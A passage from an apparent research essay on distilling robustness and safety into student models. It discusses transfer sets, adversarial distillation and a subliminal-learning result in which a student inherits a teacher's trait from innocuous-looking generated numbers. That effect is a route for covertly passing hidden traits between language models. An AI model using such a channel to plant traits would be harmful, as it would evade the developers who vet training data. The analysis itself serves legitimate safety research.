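The transfer set matters in both fields too, because a student learns mainly how its teacher responds to the inputs it sees. ARD transfers robustness better than clean distillation partly because it trains the student on attacked images. Guo and colleagues' repair similarly used harmful prompts, while Budathoki and colleagues' experiments used harmless instructions, which gave safe teachers little reason to refuse. Subliminal learning is an apparent exception, because a student can pick up a love of cats from numbers its teacher generates, but the effect is strong only between models with the same base, so a developer who wants to move safety into a different model can't rely on it.
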